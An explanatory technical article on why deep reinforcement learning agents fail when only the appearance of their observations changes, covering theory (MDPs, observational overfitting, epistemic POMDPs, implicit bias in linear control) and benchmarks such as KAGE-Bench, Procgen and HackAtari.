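# Why deep reinforcement learning policies break under superficial changes in observations, and the two hurdles of generalization

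## What are the two hurdles?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often directly from images. These agents have learned to play video games and control complex physical systems. But many are brittle and can fail in a training environment they have mastered if only its appearance changes.

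*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect in a small platform game. Agents learned to run and jump from left to right, choosing each move from a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. They were rewarded for covering new ground and penalised for jumping, idling and taking time. An episode counted as a success if the character covered nearly the whole course. The agents trained against a black background. When the background was purple but the physics and rewards were the same, their success rate fell by 92.2% and the distance they covered by 59.6%, averaged over ten training runs. These figures make the agents look better than they were, because they use the best score each run reached at any point in training. A rule that holds down "right" and "jump" whatever is on the screen succeeds 59% of the time, though it incurs heavy jump penalties. The trained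 agents would therefore have succeeded much more often on purple if they had ignored the image and followed this rule.

### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent acts: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to obtain a high return, the discounted sum of its rewards,

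$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

Many agents learn to act by learning to predict returns. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent that knew $Q$ for the optimal policy could act optimally without planning, by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

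The agent does not know $P$ or $r$ in advance, so it has to estimate values from experience. It could wait for an episode to end and record the return. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms instead use some form of temporal difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the prediction after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

The target is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the prediction moves towards it. Suppose the agent predicts 10 for the current state, receives a reward of 1, and predicts 12 for the next state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the prediction rises from 10 to 10.18. The target depends partly on the agent's own prediction for the next state, which is called bootstrapping.

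Q-learning applies the same idea to actions, and its target assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action next:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)\,]$$

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. If $w$ stands for the weights of the policy network and $J$ for its expected return, the weights move in the direction

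$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)\; Q^{\pi}(s, a)\,]$$

so that actions with high returns become more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the platform-game agents, belongs to this family. Many policy-gradient agents learn a value function as well, to reduce the noise in their updates, so the troubles of value learning can reach them too.

In a small problem, the agent can keep one table entry per state. A game screen can show far too many different images for a table, so the agent uses a neural network, which shares weights across images. This is known as function approximation. Because the weights are shared, an update for one image also changes the predictions for others, which researchers call interference. Without interference, an agent could learn nothing about images it has never received.

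### What a superficial change leaves alone

These formulas let the agent read the state directly, which the platform-game agent cannot do. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two things apart. The latent state $s$ is the underlying situation, such as the positions of the character and the obstacles. The agent receives only an observation,

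$$o = \phi_\theta(s),$$

where the function $\phi_\theta$ turns the situation into an image and the parameter $\theta$ fixes the look: background, colours, textures. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid o)$. Song and colleagues split the image further, as $\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$. The function $f$ is the same for every $\theta$ and renders what matters for play, such as the avatar, monsters and items. The function $g_\theta$ renders the rest, and $h$ combines the two. What $g_\theta$ adds are nuisance features, parts of the observation that can change without changing the best action.

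A superficial change alters only $\theta$. The transitions, the rewards, and the best action in every latent state stay the same.

When a policy reacts only to the current observation, the renderer and the policy together form a rule from latent states to actions, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \phi_\theta(s))$ (averaged over the possible images if rendering is random). Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running the network under look $\theta$ produces exactly the same distribution of states and actions as running $\pi_\theta$ in a version of the game without images. A new background therefore has the same effect as changing the policy. The character follows a different rule in the same situations, even though the weights are the same, and the whole loss of return comes from that difference.

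### Learning the task, then surviving a new look

Lyle's doctoral thesis at Oxford, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), describes two hurdles for a deep reinforcement learning agent. The agent must first learn to behave optimally in its training environment while avoiding divergence (value estimates or weights that grow without bound) and the other problems that function approximation causes. Its policy must then be robust to superficial changes in its observations.

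The training hurdle is much easier in supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, because the labels don't change. In reinforcement learning, the targets shift as the agent's predictions change, and the agent visits different states as its policy improves. The platform-game agents cleared this hurdle and played well on black backgrounds, but they still failed on purple ones.

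*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022), from the same year as the thesis, describes the two hurdles as fitting a value function that may be discontinuous and generalizing well to new observations. The difficulty in training is now accuracy, whereas the thesis stresses stability. Values change abruptly wherever a small difference in the situation has large consequences. For example, a character one step from the edge of a pit can still jump, but one step later it is falling, so two nearly identical images have very different values. The paper plots such a discontinuity in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Most function approximators tend to assign similar values to similar observations. This tendency makes abrupt changes hard to fit but helps a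 policy generalize to new images, which is why the paper calls the two challenges competing.

The thesis makes the conflict between the hurdles just as clear, although its "first" and "then" suggest a sequence. Lyle notes that the network properties associated with good generalization in supervised learning are the ones that can cause divergence in reinforcement learning. The thesis's version of the hurdles is also the more general of the two, because an agent trained by policy gradients can master its training environment without an accurate value function.

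The usual measure of robustness is the generalization gap, the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments:

$$\Delta(\pi) = J(\pi; \text{train}) - J(\pi; \text{test})$$

The test is normally zero-shot, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as giving the agent no data from the test environments and no further training in them. A typical example is the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with program-generated levels, which trains agents on 200 levels of a game and tests them on the full range. Kirk and colleagues defend the restriction because current agents often learn too slowly or too unsafely to keep learning after deployment. They also warn against relying only on the gap between training and test scores, since a model that performs at chance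 in both settings has a gap of zero, and a test set may be easier than the training set. They therefore want the gap reported alongside the test score.

### When the test itself is unfair

A generalization gap shows a failure of the agent only if some policy could have avoided it. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) therefore argue that test designers should ensure a single policy is optimal in every training and test environment. Image classification meets this requirement easily, because brightening a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

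In reinforcement learning, a single policy can easily be unable to act optimally in every environment. Irpan and Song give the example of simulated robots whose gravity varies between environments. The policy observes only the positions and velocities of the joints. It can't infer gravity from a single observation, yet the best action depends on gravity, so a policy that reacts only to the current observation can't be right under both low and high gravity. Training on the average reward will still find a best compromise, but that compromise is not optimal in each environment. This can be fixed by giving the policy either the value of gravity or a history of states and actions from which it can infer gravity. Whether a test is fair therefore depends partly on what the policy receives, and the same set of environments can be fair to one architecture but not to another.

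Most changes of appearance satisfy the principle. New wall textures in a game do not change the optimal action, so an optimal policy that ignores textures remains optimal. But a change in $\theta$ can also hide information that the agent needs. The best action in each latent state is then the same as before, but the agent can no longer tell which latent state it is in. Song and colleagues guard against this in their experiments with linear control systems by building observations with matrices chosen to preserve all information relevant to the optimal action.

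One failure in the platform game may not be entirely due to poor generalization. Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents without distracting objects and then added seven shapes identical to the character in form and colour. The success rate fell by 92.0%, almost as much as with a purple background. These agents receive one frame and no history, so they cannot identify the character by watching which of the eight shapes responds to the controls. Its position on the screen may still identify it, and an optimal policy may well exist. Even so, missing information could account for some of the drop, which is not a concern with a plain purple background.

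Two looks can also contradict each other even when neither loses information. Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes from pictures and is then tested on mirror images of them, with the controls unchanged. Each mirrored picture is also an ordinary picture of some other maze, where the opposite turn is correct, so no single rule from picture to action can be optimal in both settings. A policy that reacts only to the current image can be optimal under every look in training and testing only if, whenever several latent states produce the same image under any of those looks, the same action is best in all of them.

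The principle guarantees only that a good policy exists. Irpan and Song point out that a policy can achieve the maximum reward in the training environments and still fall short in the others. They also use ideas from cryptography to construct extreme observation functions. With these functions, generalizing well conflicts with learning from little data for agents that learn a model of their environment.

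### Failures that resemble this one

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts approaches to generalization by what they vary, including the rewards, the observations and the transitions. Changing gravity or friction, for example, changes the transitions. This may change which actions are best, so the agent may have to behave differently, whereas after a superficial change in observations it only has to keep acting as it did before.

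Adversarial perturbations and a flat purple background both change the observation without changing the task, but only the perturbations are computed by an attacker to mislead the network.

Goal misgeneralization is easier to confuse with the purple-background failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a capability failure, where the agent no longer does anything sensible. The purple-background failure is closer to a capability failure, because those agents covered less than half their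 usual distance.

Moving the coin alters the latent state, so it is not a superficial change. But a superficial change can also cause goal misgeneralization, because that term describes how the agent behaves after the change. For example, a recolouring could lead a competent agent to pursue the wrong object.

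## Why can an optimal policy fail when only the observations change?

A policy's training return depends only on its actions on the observations it encounters in training. If a policy earns the highest possible return on its training images, changing its actions on any other image leaves that return the same. With four possible actions and $N$ images that never appear in training, at least $4^N$ policies earn this return. They all act the same way on the training images but can differ on every other image.

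The platform-game agents never received a purple frame in training, so a policy that plays well on purple could have earned the same rewards as one that stands still there. A trained network's behaviour on purple therefore depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the rule that adjusts them. Researchers call the resulting tendency towards some solutions over others inductive bias. They call it implicit regularization when it comes from the architecture or the training process, without any explicit penalty on complicated solutions.

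Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also argue by comparison with supervised learning that many policies may fit the observed data but few may generalize. They treat all the looks of a game as parts of a single MDP, whereas Song and colleagues treat each look as a separate MDP. The argument holds either way because training covers only some of the possible observations.

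Policies with equal training scores can have very different test scores. Song and colleagues trained several networks designed for image classification on 100 levels of CoinRun. AlexNet-v2 and Inception-ResNet-v2 both reached a perfect training score of 10, but in testing the first scored about 3 and the second about 6.5. CoinRun levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so appearance alone may not explain these gaps.

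### The scoreboard in Sonic

A purple background is new to an agent trained on black. Other nuisance features are present throughout training and change in step with the agent's progress, so the agent can learn a shortcut, which is a rule that earns reward in training by relying on a feature whose link to the best action does not hold elsewhere.

Song and colleagues found an example in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a video game in which the character mostly runs from left to right. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, until the reward reached 5,000, and then tested them on 11 other levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. The clouds and textures move backwards as the character moves forwards, so they too indicate progress.

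The maps highlight regions that affect the agent's output, but the agent may not need those regions to play well. Two further experiments are more informative. In the first, the agent saw only the scoreboard, not the character, the enemies or the ground, and it still trained to a reward of 5,000. A likely explanation is that the game responds the same way every time, so the agent can learn which buttons to press at each reading of the timer.

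In the second experiment, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a network called IMPALA. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but the scoreboard accounts for only a little of the gap between these test scores and 5,000. The clouds and textures were still visible, and the test levels had unfamiliar layouts, which would challenge even an agent that used no shortcuts.

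Watching an agent play in its training environment may not reveal a shortcut. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced the saliency method, which blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the policy's outputs change, and repeats this across the frame. To check the method, the researchers planted a shortcut in three Atari games by adding a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert with these hints, and a control group learned with random hint pixels. All of them reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

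The saliency maps clearly separated the groups. When 31 students watched videos of two of the agents playing Breakout, 48% judged the agent with the shortcut to have the more robust strategy, and 36% chose the control agent. After they also watched the saliency videos, 26% chose the shortcut agent and 58% chose the control. These agents learned by imitation, but reward-trained agents pose the same difficulty because they too can play well in training for very different reasons.

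### Which optimal policy does training find?

Song and colleagues studied this question in the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the agent tries to minimize a quadratic cost. The best action is also linear in the state, $a = P_\star s$ for some matrix $P_\star$.

For the observation $\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$, the researchers set $f(s) = W_c s$ and $g_\theta(s) = W_\theta s$, and $h$ stacks the two:

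$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c \\ W_\theta \end{bmatrix} s$$

The signal matrix $W_c$ is the same under every look, while each look has its own random nuisance matrix $W_\theta$. Both matrices satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so either block alone contains everything the agent needs to recover $s$. The policy is a matrix $K$, with $a = Ko$. If training includes only one look, there is an optimal policy for every number $\alpha$:

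$$K_\alpha = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha P_\star W_c^\top & (1-\alpha) P_\star W_\theta^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying out gives $K_\alpha o = \alpha P_\star s + (1-\alpha) P_\star s = P_\star s$, so the policy takes the best action for every value of $\alpha$. Under a new look $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P_\star W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$. With a large nuisance block, $W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}$ is usually close to zero, so the action is only about $\alpha$ times what it should be. Only $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the nuisance block, is optimal across all looks.

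A case with a single number shows which $\alpha$ training selects. It is an invented illustration and does not come from Song and colleagues. The state $s$ and the action $a$ are numbers, and the cost is $(s + a)^2$, so the best action is $-s$. The agent observes the pair $(s, cs)$, where $c$ depends on the look, and its policy is $a = k_1 s + k_2 c s$. The cost is then

$$s^2 (1 + k_1 + c k_2)^2.$$

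In training, $c = 1$, and every pair of weights with $k_1 + k_2 = -1$ has zero cost. The two inputs are then identical, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Starting from $(0, 0)$, they reach $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. If $c$ then becomes $-1$, the action is $-\tfrac12 s + \tfrac12 s = 0$ and the cost is $s^2$, the same as before training.

| Weights $(k_1, k_2)$ | Cost at $c = 1$ (training) | Cost at $c = -1$ |
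|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 0)$, signal only | 0 | 0 |
| $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, found from zero | 0 | $s^2$ |
| $(0, -1)$, nuisance only | 0 | $4s^2$ |

More training at $c = 1$ would not help. Training adds equal amounts to $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the action at $c = -1$, which is $(k_1 - k_2)s$, stays exactly as it was before training, whatever the starting weights. Training on both values of $c$ requires $k_1 + k_2 = -1$ and $k_1 - k_2 = -1$, and the only solution is $(k_1, k_2) = (-1, 0)$. This is the basic reason for varying the observations during training.

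The signal gets a smaller share of the weight when many nuisance features carry the same information. Suppose the agent observes $s$ together with $d$ copies of it, each multiplied by a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, that stays fixed throughout training. All $1 + d$ inputs are equally large, so gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of size $1/(1+d)$. If the signs are redrawn at random for a new look, the expected cost is $\frac{d}{1+d}s^2$. With one copy, that is half the cost of doing nothing, and with nine copies it is 90%.

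### What the starting weights leave behind

In the single-number example, the nuisance feature was as informative in training as the signal. But a background that carries no information, such as plain black, can also cause failures. Let the second input be the brightness $b$ of the background, with $b = 0$ for black, so that $a = k_1 s + k_2 b$. While $b$ is 0, the weight $k_2$ has no effect on the cost, so training leaves it at its random starting value. On a brighter background, the term $k_2 b$ shifts every action by the same arbitrary amount. In an image network, the same weights process background and foreground, so they don't separate as cleanly as $k_1$ and $k_2$. But the example shows that an agent can fail on a new background without having learned to rely on the old one.

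Song and colleagues calculated the effect of the starting weights exactly for a one-step version of their linear problem, with nuisance matrices chosen to be orthogonal to one another. The expected test cost is the cost of the optimal policy with the smallest weights, plus a second part from random starting weights that training cannot remove. With 10 state dimensions, 1,000 nuisance dimensions, 10 training looks and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives about 0.05 for the first part and 50 for the second. An agent that always chose zero would have a cost of 5. However, a standard deviation of 1 is large for a policy with 1,010 inputs. With a variance of 1/1,010, which is closer to common practice for neural networks, the second part would also be about 0.05.

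From zero starting weights, gradient descent in these examples reaches the optimal policy with the smallest weights. This is known to happen in linear regression, but it does not hold for policy gradients in general. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that read the state directly but train from only a few initial states. Many policies are optimal from those states but behave differently when started elsewhere. The paper proves that the learned policy outputs zero in every direction of the state space that the agent never explored during training. Where the system's dynamics carried the agent into new directions, the agent also learned useful actions there from its early, imperfect attempts. In one system built to encourage this, with 5 state dimensions and 50-step episodes, the paper's bound puts the remaining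 error at about 2% of the error of the smallest-weight policy, which does nothing from unseen starts.

Exploration of this kind would not solve the single-number problem. The two inputs are equal in every state the agent could visit at $c = 1$, so it cannot learn from visiting more states which input will still be reliable when the look changes. To learn that, it needs to experience different looks.

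### More nuisance dimensions and larger networks

Song and colleagues also found that in the full LQR problem, where actions have consequences over many steps, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of nuisance dimensions. Quadrupling the number of dimensions would therefore about double the gap.

The theory doesn't fully explain this growth. Their one-step formula shows no such increase, because $W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$ spreads the same total amount of nuisance over more dimensions. In the single-number example, every extra copy added to the total, so the weight on the signal kept shrinking. Song and colleagues suggest that the growth comes from the multi-step problem, whose objective is not convex, so gradient descent may tend to reach worse optima.

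In the same experiments, overparameterization (using more weights than the task requires) reduced the gap. This held both when the researchers replaced the matrix $K$ with a product of several matrices, $K = K_0 K_1 \cdots K_j$, and when they widened a two-layer version. Both changes also produced a smaller overall $K$. A product of matrices is still a linear policy, so the extra layers could not represent any policy that a single matrix could not. The improvement must therefore have come from the path that gradient descent took through the same set of policies.

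The results for nonlinear networks were less consistent. Song and colleagues added nuisance dimensions to standard control tasks and trained PPO agents on ten versions of the observations. Extra layers with tanh activations improved generalization on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and wider networks with ReLU activations helped on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. But stacking tanh layers also made gradients vanish. This harmed training performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, so a change that could help with the second hurdle made the first one harder to clear.

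Bertoin and Rachelson blame overparameterization for memorization and poor generalization. An experiment by Song and colleagues counts against this as a general rule, because the number of weights alone was a poor guide to how much a network memorized. They gave convolutional networks only the nuisance part of the image in an LQR task, so the networks could succeed only by memorizing each look separately. NatureCNN, the smallest network with about 600,000 weights, could memorize 30 looks but not 50. IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA with about 823,000 weights could not memorize even 2. The networks also differed in structure, and Song and colleagues suspect that IMPALA's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, explain much of the difference.

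Formulas that bound the error of supervised networks had very little predictive power for the generalization gap of the LQR policies. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that architecture and training strongly affect which optimal policy an agent learns, but the size of the weights was not enough to predict the result.

### When one wrong action leads to another

Most of this argument would also apply to an image classifier. But an agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photograph.

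Small error rates therefore add up over an episode. If a change in appearance gives each step an independent 1% chance of a wrong action, a 100-step episode has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Some errors are harmless, but others put the agent in situations that a well-trained policy rarely enters because it has learned to avoid them. Training return constrains the policy least in those situations, so a further error may be more likely there.

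*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes an agent that has to walk through a maze and receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. In an unfamiliar maze, the agent mistakes a wall for an opening and walks into it. The picture stays the same, so a deterministic policy that reacts only to the current picture chooses the same move again, and can keep doing so until the episode ends.

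In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) isolated this effect with an image-guessing game. In each episode, the agent sees one picture of a clothing item from the FashionMNIST dataset and must guess which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses. The researchers trained an agent with deep Q-learning on 10,000 pictures and gave it the outcome of every possible guess for each one, so inadequate exploration could not explain the results.

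The trained agent named the same category at every step. This is optimal in training because the first guess is right and the episode ends, so later guesses never affect the return. If the first guess on a new picture is wrong, the agent repeats it 20 times.

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence from training makes a picture 90% likely to be a coat and 10% likely to be a shirt. An agent that always guesses "coat" makes $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ wrong guesses on average. An agent that guesses "coat" first and switches to "shirt" if that fails averages 0.1 wrong guesses. Switching requires remembering the first guess, which a policy that reacts only to the picture cannot do. The best policy without memory guesses randomly. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without discounting or a time limit, it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Here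 that means guessing "coat" three times in four, for an average of 0.6 wrong guesses.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the Q-learning agent with two variants. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but the Q-learning agent did worst on new pictures.

### Uncertainty about the environment

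Ghosh and colleagues explain the result with what they call an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent does not observe the full state. "Epistemic" refers to the agent's limited knowledge. Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn from its training environments. Many possible environments $M$ agree with $D$ but differ elsewhere, and a probability distribution $P(M \mid D)$ describes how likely each one is. At the start of a test episode, it is as though someone draws an environment from this distribution and does not tell the agent which one it is. If the distribution is right, the expected test return of a policy is

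$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[\,J(\pi; M)\,].$$

In the guessing game, each $M$ is a different labelling rule that fits all the training labels. The picture determines its true label, so the game is fully observable. An agent is uncertain about the label only if it has not seen enough pictures to know the rule. A wrong guess eliminates some of the candidate rules, so memory helps.

The same interpretation applies to the single-number example. After training at $c = 1$, the agent has no evidence about which of its two inputs is the real state. When it then receives the pair $(1, -1)$, the best action is $-1$ if the first input is the state and $+1$ if the second is. If both are equally likely, the expected cost of an action $a$ is $\tfrac12(1+a)^2 + \tfrac12(-1+a)^2 = 1 + a^2$, which is lowest at $a = 0$. The policy found by gradient descent does nothing under the new look, so it is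 the best single response to this uncertainty. An agent that had several tries and could see its costs could do better by testing one of the actions and remembering the result.

The best policy at test time may not be among those that are optimal in training. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With practice it reads every training map perfectly, so training on reward favours the map. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better, but that strategy scored worse in every training zoo, so even a careful choice among the policies with the top training score would have missed it.

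Ghosh and colleagues argue that better network design cannot fully solve the problem, because the training objective is wrong for an agent with limited experience. Whether this argument applies to superficial changes depends on what the agent can assume in advance. They acknowledge that uncertainty does no harm if one policy is optimal in every environment that remains possible. An agent built to ignore backgrounds would have no uncertainty about purple ones, but an agent without that assumption that has seen only black backgrounds cannot rule out that purple calls for different actions.

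They also proposed an algorithm, LEEP, which trains several policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. It penalizes each policy for departing from a combined policy, which keeps an action available if any of the individual policies favours it. With four policies and the usual 200 training levels, LEEP earned higher test returns than PPO on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy, which did not repeat its mistakes indefinitely. LEEP's test return did not decline in this way.

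The LEEP experiments tested new levels rather than familiar levels with a new look, so they do not show how much LEEP would help on a purple background. LEEP's combined policy also has no memory, so it can act more randomly when its members disagree but cannot try one alternative after another, as the best player of the guessing game does. Even an agent with memory can learn from its first mistake only if it survives, and a platform-game character may not get another try after jumping into a pit.

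## How large are the failures, and how are they measured?

The size of a generalization gap depends heavily on what the test changes. Some researchers test agents on new levels made by the same program as the training levels. Others alter the images in a task the agent has already learned, or edit the contents of a familiar game. Few of these tests change only the appearance.

### New levels and new images

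Tests on new levels show how much variety an agent needs in training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and trained agents on up to 16,000 levels. The agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting remained even at 16,000. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that Procgen agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance, far more than the usual 200 training levels.

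Test levels differ from training levels in layout as well as appearance, so an agent may fail just because it has never had to make a particular jump. Both sets of levels also come from the same generator, so this kind of test doesn't cover appearances that the generator never produces.

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) takes a standard set of simulated control tasks and varies the colours, moves the camera and plays videos in the background. The physics and rewards stay the same, so these changes are superficial as long as the agent can still make out the robot. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks, including driving, indoor navigation and manipulation with a robotic hand. It varies textures, lighting and camera angles, but also the structure of the scene and the robot's body. A different body can require different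 actions, so an average over all these types of variation would mix superficial changes with changes to the task.

A policy that handles one kind of altered image well may not handle another. In adversarial training, an agent learns while an attacker makes tiny changes to its observations to mislead it. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested Atari policies on more natural changes, such as shifts in brightness and rotation. Adversarially trained policies were more sensitive to these changes than ordinarily trained policies were. Both kinds of policy received the same altered images, so missing information can't explain the difference.

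### Early tests on Atari games

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable copy of the Atari game Amidar. The player walks around a grid, avoids five enemies and earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time. The researchers trained a deep Q-network and then made small changes before the start of a game, such as moving the player or filling in up to four segments.

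In one example, filling in a single segment put the agent closer to finishing the level but reduced its reward by about a factor of ten. After changes of this kind, the agent mostly stood still and often covered no segments before the game ended. The agent also overestimated how much reward it would earn from the unfamiliar states, although its errors in ordinary play were small and centred on zero.

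These edits alter the latent state, so they are not superficial, but they show that an agent can depend on details that barely matter to the task. Starting each training game with 50 random actions almost doubled the agent's reward under all the edits, whereas training for longer made it slightly worse at coping with them.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used the alternative modes built into the original Atari games. They trained a deep Q-network on a game's default mode, then compared its score in another mode with the score of a network trained from scratch in that mode. In one mode of Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a busy road, the cars look the same as in the default mode, but some speed up and slow down. The network trained on the default mode scored 15.8 in this mode, while the network trained from scratch scored 29.9.

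Two other modes come closer to changing only the observations. One hides the bricks in Breakout until the ball hits them, and the other hides the aliens in Space Invaders until the player shoots them. The transferred agents scored 43.4 in Breakout and 179 in Space Invaders, compared with 67.6 and 518 for agents trained from scratch, which also lacked the hidden information. The gap in Breakout is less certain than the one in Space Invaders because Breakout scores varied widely between training runs.

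### Editing a game's memory

The built-in modes offer few purely visual changes, and the source code of the Atari games is not public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead overwrites parts of the game's working memory as it runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move. The right cell can be hard to find. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and changing one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

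The 2024 version contained 50 variations of 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games and used it for a much larger test. The main comparison covers 17 games and either 30 or 32 variations. The paper gives both numbers, but its appendix lists 32 by name.

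The researchers tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels. DQN is the standard deep Q-network, and C51, MDQN and i-DQN are later variants of it. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. IMPALA here means the training method, for which researchers designed the network of the same name. All six trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Each agent then played 30 episodes of each variation without further training.

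To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues first subtracted the score of random button presses from the agent's score. If this leaves $d_0$ points in the original game and $d_1$ points in the variation, the performance change is

$$\frac{d_1 - d_0}{|d_0|}.$$ When the researchers turned the paddle and ball in Breakout red, IMPALA's score fell from 303 to 76. Random play scores about 1 in both versions, so the performance change is about −75%. A value near −100% means that the agent plays no better than chance.

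IMPALA held up best of the six algorithms, and its average score on the variations was still above that of expert human players. But its performance fell by more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested with people, and the other algorithms fared worse.

The measure has to account for random play, as the published scores for Bowling show. Bowling appears to be one of IMPALA's ten drops, even though the agent's raw score rose from 45 to 62. The variation leaves only two pins in play, and random button presses score about 90 on it.

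The ten drops are also a poor measure of superficial failure. Only the drops in Boxing and Breakout come from simple recolouring. Most of the others come from changes to the game itself, such as using a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man or removing all enemies from Seaquest.

### When only the colours change

The full set of variations includes several more recolourings and two small shifts of the protective shields in Space Invaders. Moving an object changes the latent state, so the shifts are not strictly superficial, but people often fail to notice them and the best strategy hardly changes. The table gives raw scores before and after each change.

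| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
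| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

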